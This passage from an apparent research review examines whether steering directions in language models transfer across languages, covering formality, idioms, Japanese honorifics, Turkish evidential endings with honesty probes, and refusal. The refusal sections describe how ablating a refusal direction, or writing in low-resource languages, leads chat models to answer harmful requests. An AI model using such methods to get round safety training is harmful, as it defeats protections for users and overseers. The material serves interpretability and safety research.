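| Hebrew | Yes | None | −0.40 |
| Japanese | No | Verb endings | −0.51 |
| Thai | No | Particles and choice of pronoun | −0.50 |
| German | No | Polite "you" | −0.46 |
| Amharic | No | Polite "you" | −0.44 |
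| Hindi | No | Polite "you" | −0.43 |
| Georgian | No | Polite "you" | −0.33 |

Steering worked in all six languages that Kialy and colleagues had not used to find the features. Average formality in these languages fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Kialy and colleagues tested directions made from random features only in English and German, where they had almost no effect. The model also used local slang instead of translating English expressions. In Russian, for instance, it called a film a *bomba* ("a blast").

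The correlations don't follow the grammar of politeness. Japanese and English have the same correlation, while Georgian and German, which both have a polite "you", differ. However, these correlations measure how consistently GPT-4o-mini's ratings follow the steering strength, so errors in the ratings weaken them. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings across four languages: 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Kialy and colleagues didn't compare them with human ratings in the other five languages, so Georgian's low correlation could come from poor ratings.

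English also influenced the results. About 10% of completions switched out of the target language, mostly into English, and more often when steering towards informality. Many of the shared features promote English words such as "dudes" and "vibes". One feature that distinguished slang in Hebrew and Russian, but not in English, still promoted "stupid" and "gonna". Kialy and colleagues suggest that the shared features may partly form a hub centred on English. But language switching can't explain the Japanese result, because more than 95% of the Japanese completions stayed in Japanese.

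Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, found similar transfer from English to Finnish. They computed one direction for a conversational style and another for an exaggeratedly jolly one, using 157 English podcast excerpts and rewritten versions of them. They then steered Poro, a model trained on both languages, while it answered 100 questions. A second model judged the steered answer more conversational in 92% of cases in English and 83% in Finnish. For the jolly style, the figures were 98% and 96%. Emojis and exclamation marks, which work in any language, probably helped the jolly style. The conversational direction sometimes made the Finnish ungrammatical, and the second model counted at least one such answer as a success.

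### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Researchers can use figurative language to test whether a steering direction transfers between languages when no grammar requires speakers to mark the concept. Idioms are fixed phrases, while sarcasm often depends on context alone. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied idioms, sarcasm, metaphor and irony in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German.

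The direction for each language and figure of speech was the difference between the mean activations on up to 500 figurative examples and on an equal number of literal image captions. Four models continued other captions with this direction added, and a separate model judged whether the result contained the intended figure. The table gives averages for directions applied in a language other than the one they were computed from.

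| Figure of speech | Without steering | With steering | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | +17.2 |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | +5.6 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | +5.1 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | +1.0 |
| All 408 comparisons | 12.1% | 20.4% | +8.3 |

Metaphor gained the most points, but irony tripled from a much lower starting rate. Sarcasm hardly increased, but it was also difficult to steer within a single language. Directions from the same language produced a significant increase in 38% of the sarcasm tests, compared with 88% of the metaphor tests. Sarcasm's poor transfer is therefore little evidence that languages represent it differently.

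Results also varied by language pair. In Qwen3-8B, directions from other languages increased figurative language in German by 14.3 to 26.3 points, depending on the source language, while German's own directions added only 12.4 in German. Bengali directions added an average of 18.9 points in other languages, but directions from other languages had almost no effect in Bengali (−0.6). The Bengali examples evidently contained a usable direction, so the difficulty seems to arise when the model writes Bengali.

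Another model, Ministral-3-8B, did better, gaining 4.4 to 8.7 points in Bengali when steered with directions from other languages. Liu and colleagues also asked both models directly for a particular figure of speech in Bengali. Ministral produced it 61.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 20.8%. This suggests that Qwen3-8B's weaker command of figurative Bengali limits steering, as we would expect under the rival explanation based on training data.

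For each language, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from the other languages to find out what the languages share. This average worked at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing the shared part from a language's own direction weakened steering in all 24.

However, the shared part isn't specific to one figure of speech. In a smaller test in English and Chinese, steering with the average direction for the intended figure of speech raised that figure's rate from 16.1% to 25.3%. Steering with an average of the directions for the other figures raised it to 22.8%, almost three-quarters of the gain. Much of the direction may therefore represent a difference between plain captions and livelier prose.

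Liu and colleagues computed a steering direction from 50 more closely matched pairs of Chinese sentences. The two sentences in each pair had roughly the same meaning, such as the equivalents of "His words are knives" and "His words are hurtful". The direction still raised the rate of metaphor in English from 30% to 83%.

Steering also damaged the text. In Qwen3-8B, the share of continuations with low coherence scores rose from 1.5% to 20.9% when the direction came from another language. These results are still evidence that languages can share a usable direction without obligatory marking, but they don't rule out that obligatory marking makes a direction clearer.

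### Tone and grammar in Japanese

Steering makes Japanese text less formal, but this doesn't settle whether it changes the grammar of politeness. Japanese speakers can choose slang and polite verb endings separately, as these versions of a comment on a film show:

| | Ordinary words: "The film was interesting" | Slang: "The film was seriously awesome" |
|---|---|---|
| Polite ending | *Eiga wa omoshirokatta desu* | *Eiga wa maji de yabakatta desu* |
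| Plain ending | *Eiga wa omoshirokatta* | *Eiga wa maji de yabakatta* |

The adjective *yabai*, here in the past form *yabakatta*, literally means "dangerous" but is also slang for "awesome", much like the English words that Kialy and colleagues chose. Steering might add such slang and keep *desu*, or remove *desu* and keep the ordinary words. Either change could lower a single formality score. The later layers may well produce a plain ending once steering has made the text informal, just as they produce the right plural ending in each language. Kialy and colleagues didn't count verb endings, so their results don't show whether this happens.

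Plain endings can also be formal. *Kekka wa tsugi no tōri de aru* ("The results are as follows") has no politeness ending but is typical of academic writing. GPT-4o-mini's instructions described the top of the scale as "very formal, professional, academic", so this sentence should score highly.

Correct politeness also depends on who is speaking, to whom and about whom. Florian Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, describes Japanese honorifics as a mandatory system of respectful, humble and polite registers. Suppose an employee wants to say that Tanaka, her manager, is coming:

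- To a colleague: *Tanaka-buchō ga irasshaimasu*. "Manager Tanaka is coming", with a respectful verb.
- To a client: *Tanaka ga mairimasu*. "Tanaka is coming", with a humble verb and no title.

The humble verb is correct when speaking to the client because Tanaka belongs to the speaker's side. If steering made the model use respectful verbs more often, it could make this sentence wrong without making it sound less formal. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems that translate English into Japanese often make similar errors, producing text that is too casual or honorifics that don't fit.

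### Politeness in sentence vectors

Freenor and Alvarez compared politeness with negation and conditionality, which turns a statement into one with an "if". They used embedding models, which represent a whole sentence as one vector but don't write text. They scaled the vectors to length one, so that each sentence is a point on a sphere. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the vectors n and v for a sentence and its changed version, such as a more polite one. Find the direction and distance of the shortest path from n to v along the sphere, written logₙ(v).
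2. Rotate the sphere so that n lands on a fixed reference point. The rotated change is R(n) logₙ(v), where R(n) is the rotation.
3. Average these changes over many pairs.
4. Rotate the average back to a new sentence, move the sentence's vector along the sphere by that amount, and compare the result with the vector of its actual changed version.

GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 pairs for each change, in English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. In English it expressed politeness with devices such as hedges and conditional verbs, and the options for Japanese also included polite word forms. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness.

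Results for politeness varied most across models and languages, with a standard deviation of 0.060, so the small gap in the averages means little. Freenor and Alvarez also measured how far the learned changes outperformed random ones. For politeness, changes learned in another language kept 77%, 90% and 95% of the advantage of changes learned in the same language, across the three embedding models. For negation, they kept 84%, 95% and 95%.

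Politeness therefore transfers nearly as well as negation by this measure, including to and from Japanese. But a polite sentence and its neutral version have mostly the same meaning, so their vectors would be fairly similar even without the predicted change. A vector could also represent a polite request in general without specifying a verb form. The embedding models didn't produce sentences, so the experiment couldn't test whether the honorifics would be correct.

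### Honorifics inside a Japanese model

Florian Braun examined TinySwallow-1.5B, a small model specialised in Japanese. He wrote 56 pairs of scenarios that differed in the social relationship and therefore in the register the speaker should use. In one kind, a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager. A probe at the last token of the prompt identified the required register with 96% accuracy, compared with 64% for a random direction.

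The model chose the right form far less reliably than its activations represented the social situation. It preferred the correct continuation to an incorrect one in 55% of one set of scenarios and 34% of the other, when guessing would give 50%. Braun also reports that the model's preference flipped with the scenario in 93% of pairs, but this figure may include shifts too small to change its choice. If the scenario reverses which continuation is correct, a model that changes its choice within a pair is right twice or wrong twice. Changed choices in 93% of pairs would therefore limit the difference between the two accuracies to 7 points, and the actual difference is more than 20.

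The opposite happened with *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give". Speakers use *kureru* when someone gives something to them or their group, and *ageru* when the giving goes the other way. The probe did worse than chance, at 38%, yet the model preferred the right verb about 80% of the time. Braun suggests that the model computes this distinction as it generates text, in which case a researcher who looked for a direction only at the end of the prompt would miss it.

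Braun designed a steering method based on these probes but did not test it. His scenarios were all in Japanese, so they can't show whether a politeness direction found in English would work in Japanese.

### How to score both tone and grammar

A better experiment would measure tone and honorific grammar separately. Researchers could write pairs of Japanese scenarios, half requiring polite endings and half requiring plain ones, with some about the speaker's own manager and others about a client's. Native speakers would list the acceptable verb forms before any steering. The researchers would then compare three directions of equal length:

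- an English direction from pairs such as "Could you send the report?" and "Send the report"
- a Japanese direction from pairs that differ only in their polite and plain endings
- a random direction

Software should check verb endings, because language models judge them unreliably. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) found this in *LoCar*, an evaluation of Korean in-car assistants. Judges based on language models often confused neighbouring speech levels, and agreed with human annotators on 69% of cases. Agreement rose to 94% when they added a program that checked the ending of every sentence and rejected any answer with a wrong one, so that the judges assessed only the answers that passed.

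The same approach would work in languages that mark politeness elsewhere in their grammar. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) examines the honorific pronouns and verb forms that models use in Hindi and Bengali, including in texts they first wrote in English and then translated.

Checking verb endings can't show whether *irasshaimasu* refers to the right person, so native speakers would have to judge that. To score tone without the endings influencing the rating, the researchers could convert every verb to its plain form and then ask raters how formal the remaining words sound.

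The researchers would also need to report results for polite and plain scenarios separately, because a direction that makes the model add *desu* everywhere would succeed in every polite scenario and fail in every plain one. To check the model's Japanese, they could test whether it uses the right endings when the prompt explicitly asks for them.

If the argument from grammar is right, the English direction will change the tone about as much as the Japanese direction does, but will change the verb endings much less. If the English direction changed both as well as the Japanese direction does, premise 3 would be hard to defend for politeness. If even the Japanese direction didn't change the endings, the use of English examples would not explain the failure.

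## Evidentiality and honesty: a category that English grammar lacks

English leaves evidentiality, the marking of how a speaker knows something, to optional words, just as Thai does with tense. In Turkish, someone who watched Ahmet arrive says *Ahmet geldi* ("Ahmet came"), while someone who heard about it from a neighbour or worked it out from the coat in the hall says *Ahmet gelmiş*. In English, "Ahmet came" is correct in all three situations. A model writing Turkish usually has to choose between the two endings to report a past event, so it can make a true claim and still mislead readers about the evidence for it.

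### What an English honesty direction could miss

Researchers usually look for a truth or honesty direction by comparing true statements with false ones, or honest answers with lies. Suppose Ahmet has arrived, the model knows this only from an email, and a user asks in Turkish whether he came. The model could give four answers:

| Answer | Claim | Implied source |
|---|---|---|
| *Ahmet geldi* | True | First-hand knowledge |
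| *Ahmet gelmiş* | True | Report or inference |
| *Ahmet gelmedi* ("didn't come") | False | First-hand knowledge |
| *Ahmet gelmemiş* ("didn't come") | False | Report or inference |

A direction computed from true and false English sentences separates the first two answers from the last two. Adding it might turn *gelmedi* into *geldi*, which corrects the claim but still implies first-hand knowledge. The pair "Ahmet came" and "Ahmet didn't come" doesn't express the difference between *geldi* and *gelmiş*, so the direction may have no component for it.

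But an honesty direction could also include caution, if the honest English examples contain more phrases like "as far as I know". The model's later layers might then express that caution in Turkish with *-miş*, so the English direction would, as a side effect, change the implied source of the information, whether or not that ending suited the situation.

The labels "witnessed" and "not witnessed" also oversimplify. Turkish writers use *-di* for historical events that nobody alive saw, and encyclopedias often use *-miştir*, a formal ending that presents something as established. Karakaş and Şimşek describe a long debate about whether *-di* marks direct knowledge at all. *-di* may be a plain past tense that hearers interpret as first-hand in typical contexts.

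### How people and models choose the ending

In an April 2026 study, Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether the choice of ending depends on how trustworthy the source is. They asked 75 native speakers in Turkey to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". Each person completed 20 sentences with a trusted source, 20 with a less trusted one and 20 unrelated sentences. Whether the source is trusted or less trusted, the speaker has only a report, so a strict rule about sources would require *-miş* every time.

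They then gave 200 such sentences to ten models in three formats: free completion, completion with an instruction to use the past tense, and a choice between two words. The table shows how often the answer ended in *-di*, excluding answers with neither ending.

| | Trusted source | Less trusted source | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, free completion | 67.7% | 51.8% | 15.9 |
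| Gemma-3-27B, free completion | 98.5% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B, told to use the past | 97.9% | 84.5% | 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B, choice of two words | 78.9% | 66.3% | 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B tuned for Turkish, choice of two words | 60.0% | 44.0% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, choice of two words | 81.0% | 77.0% | 4.0 |

Native speakers didn't follow the strict rule. They used *-di* slightly more often than *-miş* even when the source was a neighbour, and much more often when it was an official message. The ending seems to express how strongly the speaker vouches for a claim as well as where the claim came from.

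The models were less consistent. In free completion, even Gemma-3-27B produced either of the two endings only 64.5% of the time, and one model, Orbita, used *-di* more after less trusted sources. The significance tests for this format overstate the evidence because they count three nearly identical runs of each sentence as separate observations. The tests for the format with an instruction to use the past tense count each sentence once, and Gemma-3-27B's shift is still clear (p = 0.0015).

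When the models chose between two words, eight of the nine with usable answers picked *-di* more often after a trusted source, though no single model's shift was significant after correction for multiple tests. Karakaş and Şimşek point out that accuracy was close to chance, at 58% or less, when *-di* is counted as the right answer after trusted sources and *-miş* after the others. Native speakers would also score only about 58% by this standard, so the low accuracy doesn't show that models choose worse than people.

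A clearer problem is that some models nearly always chose the same ending. Novus-7B picked *-di* at least 98% of the time and Trendyol-LLM-7B never did. Since *-di* was always option A, these results might partly reflect a preference for an option letter.

Karakaş and Şimşek also examined two models' attention to the words naming the source. In Gemma-3-27B, this attention differed between trusted and less trusted sources, mainly in a few later layers, while the smaller Gemma model showed no reliable difference. They treat this analysis as exploratory, partly because the source names may differ in length.

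### A perfect score in four languages

For an English honesty direction to work in Turkish, the model should at least represent honesty similarly in both languages. The most impressive evidence of similarity across languages comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026). Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about capital cities, either directly or with instructions to play a character who gives a false answer. A probe trained only on English answers separated honest answers from lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000 in each language. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

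Only the lies followed a role-play instruction, so the probe could have scored perfectly by detecting role-play rather than lying, and the model may represent role-play similarly in all five languages. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to rule out an effect of length, but the lying prompts still contained the role-play instruction. In a separate test without a change of language, probes trained on lies from role-play and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, had an average AUC of 0.873 within the same model family.

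Truth probes can depend on wording even within English. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a well-known probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that used "smaller" instead, the probe was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. A score as low as 7% means the probe consistently distinguished true statements from false ones but reversed the labels.

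Nyoma also tried steering with the deception direction in the same small Qwen model. Adding it to honest answers did not produce a coherent lie in any of eight cases. At moderate strength the model's output expressed uncertainty, and at high strength it was nonsense. Subtracting the direction from lies never restored the truth. So even if a direction detects lies perfectly, steering with it might not make a model honest, in English or any other language.

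A wrong evential ending also differs from a lie about a capital city, because the claim may be true and the model may not be trying to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested separate probes for 16 kinds of deception. For only eight of those kinds was the matching probe among the three best at detecting it. All the tests were in English.

### Turkish, Hindi and other languages

None of Nyoma's four test languages requires speakers to mark how they know something. Russian, Chinese and Spanish speakers can use optional expressions, such as Chinese *tīngshuō*, "I hear". German comes closest with two verb forms, but they are also optional. *Er soll krank sein* means "He is said to be ill", and journalists often use a special verb form to report other people's claims, as in *er sei krank*.

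Turkish does appear in one study of truth probes. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 true and false claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They fitted a separate probe for each language, so they didn't test whether an English probe works in Turkish. Outside English, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.823 for the models' own verdicts. The gap was largest for Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's verdicts were close to guessing (0.523) but a probe reached 0.871.

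Ahmad and colleagues then corrected the activations in each language in three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation for that language.
2. Rotate the result so that claims line up with their English translations as closely as possible.
3. Add the average English activation.

They fitted this correction on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. On average, it closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages. This suggests that the models represent truth in every language, but partly along different directions, so an uncorrected English direction would work less well in other languages. Grammar is an unlikely cause, because Portuguese was one of the languages that gained most. With the correction, the AUC of Mistral-7B's verdicts in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896.

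The study can't show whether Turkish endings matter. The sample claims are in the present tense, which doesn't require a choice between *-di* and *-miş*, and the models answered with a one-word verdict.

Detectors for hallucinations, meaning answers that a model makes up or gets wrong, transfer between languages less well than Nyoma's probe. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) had four models answer factual questions in five languages. On questions about capitals, a detector trained on English answers had an average AUC of about 0.80 in English but only about 0.52 in Urdu. In Urdu, a detector trained on Urdu answers reached 0.70, and one trained on all five languages reached 0.67. Even in German, which is much closer to English, the English detector scored 20–25% lower than in English on the three sets of simple factual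 questions.

These detectors read the model's final layer, which may be more specific to each language than the middle layers. But *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) combined measurements from across the layers and also found that transfer between English and Arabic was consistently worse than training and testing in one language.

Results for mixed Hindi and English look better. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) had three models answer 5,674 questions about short texts, in Hindi, English or a mixture. Probes trained on Hindi or English answers had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99 on the mixture, and the Hindi probes did better in all six comparisons.

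The mixed questions were Hindi questions in which software had replaced some nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. The grammar stayed Hindi, which could explain the Hindi probes' advantage. But the Hindi probes were also trained on the original versions of the same questions, so they may have benefited from familiar content. The scores are also based on few correct answers. Mistral answered less than 1% of the 2,242 mixed questions correctly by Singh's measure, so its best score of 0.991 depends on at most 22 correct answers.

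Singh also describes strong transfer from English to French, Bangla and Amharic in *MultiHaluDet* (2026). That study translated existing questions and answers and kept their labels. Datta and colleagues instead had the models answer in each language, which is closer to ordinary use and allowed the mistakes to differ between languages.

### Does a mostly English model represent evidentiality?

No study seems to have steered evidentiality in Turkish or any other language. The nearest work, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), tries to make a model's factual answers to English prompts agree with its answers in other languages. Steering changed the results on specific benchmarks but didn't clearly carry over to other questions, and adding context to the prompt worked well. The paper leaves more distant languages, such as Korean, to future work.

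A first experiment could compare a direction from Turkish pairs like *geldi* and *gelmiş*, one from English pairs like "I saw Ahmet come" and "I heard that Ahmet came", and an ordinary English truth direction. Researchers would add each direction to the model's activations while it retells an event in Turkish, and count the verb endings separately from errors of fact. There is often no single right ending, so they would compare the model's counts with how often native speakers choose each ending for the same events.

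Counting only overconfident claims would be misleading, because a model that used *-miş* everywhere would make none. Tests of truthfulness already have a similar problem. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark that counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Llama-3-70B, before training to follow instructions, was truthful in 58% of its Spanish answers and 36% of its English ones. But only 67% of the Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% in English.

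The English pairs in this experiment would be useful only if models treat phrases like "I heard" as information about a source. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding "I've heard it's" or "I'm sure" to a question changed how accurately models answered. It also cites a large test in which models were close to chance at judging which sources were reliable, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity. A model could therefore have a usable direction for "hearsay" and still apply it to the wrong sources.

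It is harder to tell whether a model trained mostly on English represents the Turkish category at the layers where researchers steer. Shared grammatical features already seem biased towards English. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found a similar imbalance in the choice of output language. Srivastav computed a direction between two languages and added it at many layers and strengths, in models from four families. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language and not too repetitive.

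| Model and languages | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-9B, English and Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama-8B, English and Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-12B, English and Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen-2B, English and Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama-1B, English and Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

Steering towards English was easier in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. The Chinese results may exaggerate the imbalance, because the test measured only the share of Chinese characters, so almost any other text could pass as English. But the Spanish results, which come from a program that identifies languages, show the same pattern.

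Removing the language direction also tended to shift the output towards English. When Srivastav ablated it at the last layer of Qwen-2B, the share of Chinese characters in Chinese output fell from 89% to 18%. English seems to be a kind of default for these models. This could make evidentiality harder to steer if steering also pulls the output towards English, which doesn't have the choice between *-di* and *-miş*. But a model can write in English by default and still represent distinctions it uses only in Turkish, so the default doesn't show that the category is missing.

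Languages may also share some kinds of meaning more than others. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic words in 81 languages, using two older models that represent text but don't write it. Within each language they measured how similar every pair of words was, such as "fire" and "water", then checked whether other languages ranked the pairs in the same order. The rankings agreed more for words about properties, time, numbers and human activities than for words about nature and motion.

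However, agreement was low everywhere. The average correlation between two languages' rankings was about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in the other, perhaps because these models represent isolated words poorly. The 21 words that Wang and colleagues class as grammatical include question words and quantifiers but no verb endings. Their results give a reason to test evidentiality separately from other concepts, but we can't use them to predict whether an English direction would change *geldi* to *gelmiş*.

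## Refusal directions across languages

Grammar should have little influence on refusal. A chat model refuses requests that it classifies as potentially harmful, and no known grammar requires speakers to mark a request as harmful. In Japanese, *Pan no yakikata o oshiete kudasai* ("Please tell me how to bake bread") and *Pasupōto no gizō hōhō o oshiete kudasai* ("Please tell me how to forge a passport") have the same structure and the same polite ending. As in English, only the vocabulary shows which request is harmful.

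Wang and colleagues describe refusal as a pragmatic function that all human languages have, although its wording varies with language and culture. The wording depends on grammar, since a model that refuses in Korean has to choose a politeness ending, but later layers can supply the wording, as they do with plural endings. So if the argument from grammar is right, an English refusal direction should transfer about as well as an English negation direction. If it fails in some language, the cause is more likely to be scarce training data or uneven safety training than grammar. Premise 4 applies whatever the cause, because the direction can only work if it overlaps with what the model uses to refuse in that language.

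### Transfer among fourteen languages

Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction largely controls refusal in English. When they removed it, chat models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. To test other languages, Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless English requests with Google translations into 13 languages: German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the responses into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to determine whether the models had complied.

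Removing the English direction sharply increased the share of harmful requests that the models answered, in every model and in all the languages where they had mostly refused. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked just as well, and the three models in this test then answered about 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B answered no harmful requests in most languages. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports signs that English and Chinese also share a refusal direction in a model that writes by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right.

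These languages encode tense and politeness differently, but this didn't stop the transfer. The argument from grammar predicts such transfer for a concept that no language marks grammatically, so the result isn't evidence about whether premise 3 is true of tense or politeness.

The directions were also nearly parallel, with consistently high cosines at the layer and token where Wang and colleagues had found the source language's direction. Ablation may not need a perfect match, because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome and removing part of the signal may be enough to prevent it. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, ablating one removes about half (0.7²) of the signal along the other. A model that needs more than half of the signal to refuse would then comply every time. The change in behaviour can therefore transfer almost completely even if the directions differ quite a lot.

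Yoruba was the exception. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba requests even without any intervention. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma reduced the share of harmful Yoruba requests it answered only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. They apply the label loosely, because they include Thai even though Qwen2.5-7B answered 21% of the harmful Thai requests.

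Their explanation for failures outside English is that the models don't separate harmful from harmless requests clearly enough. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance from those in the other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a = 3 and b = 4, then s = 0.25. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table compares the average score with the share of harmful requests each model answered.

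| | Llama-3.1-8B: answered | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Gemma-2-9B: answered | Gemma-2-9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

In Gemma, harmful and harmless requests are least separated in Yoruba, the language in which the model is least safe. In Llama, they are better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet the model answered over 20 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the separation score even though the group is close to the harmless one. Whatever the explanation, the score is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse.

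### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so its results may not hold for other low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) added three languages: Belarusian, a Slavic language close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Belarusian is in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1.

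Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the rate to 1% in Belarusian and by just over half in Bashkir and Tajik, to 41% and 43%.

Removing a direction is harder to interpret in these languages, because the model already answers nearly everything. Without the English direction, the rate in Tajik rose from 92.0% to 99.1%, or 7.1 points. In Belarusian it rose by 75 points. But the Tajik rate could have risen by only 8 points, so Ivanova divides each increase by the largest possible one:

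Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For Tajik this gives (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) = 0.071 / 0.080 = 0.89, so removing the English direction had 89% of its maximum possible effect. A value near 0 means removing the direction had almost no effect, and a negative value means the model refused more often afterwards. The table gives Δ for each combination.

| Direction found in | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
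|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. This is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised the rate from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The Tajik direction must therefore overlap with what the model uses for refusal in those languages.

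The correction also magnifies small changes when the starting rate is high. If Ivanova's test set has 572 requests, like the original, the model refused only about 46 of them in Tajik, so one more or one fewer refusal changes Δ by about 0.02, compared with 0.002 in English. The −1.3 for Bashkir corresponds to a fall from 87.9% to 72.2%, which is too large to be chance but much less dramatic than the corrected number. Adding the Bashkir and Tajik directions would be a better test in these two languages, since the model could refuse many more requests, but Ivanova added only the English one.

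A likely reason for the weak directions is that the model so rarely refuses in Bashkir and Tajik. Wang and colleagues left out harmful examples that the model showed no inclination to refuse. In Tajik, this filter would remove most of the harmful examples. Without it, most of them would be requests that the model answers. Either way, the examples would contain little contrast between refusing and complying. The problem resembles that of the collapsed Finnish pairs, although the cause here is the model's behaviour rather than grammar.

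Script can't explain the pattern, because all three languages use Cyrillic letters. Ancestry doesn't explain it either, because the model behaves similarly in Tajik and Bashkir, though only Tajik is distantly related to Belarusian and English. Both are low-resource languages in which the model's safety training barely works, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Translation quality is another possible cause, because a bad translation could hide the harm in a request. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and is least confident about Bashkir. The results also come from a single model.

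### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and groups them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

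Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. They scored every request by how far its activation extended along this direction. In most of the 23 languages, the scores distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85, and the worst results in low-resource languages were still far above chance. This was true even in languages where the model seldom refused.

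Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, however. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. If harmless English requests score about 1 and harmful ones about 8, it refuses only the harmful ones. If harmless Swahili requests score about −1 and harmful ones about 4, the scores still separate the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses nothing. A stronger push along the same direction would fix this, and Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did need a stronger push in low-resource languages to reach its highest refusal rate. The model still answered some harmful requests, so low scores don't fully explain the failures.

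The AUC may also overstate how well the models detect harm. The harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from different collections, so they differ in topic and style as well. A direction computed from them could achieve a high AUC partly by separating the requests by topic and style.

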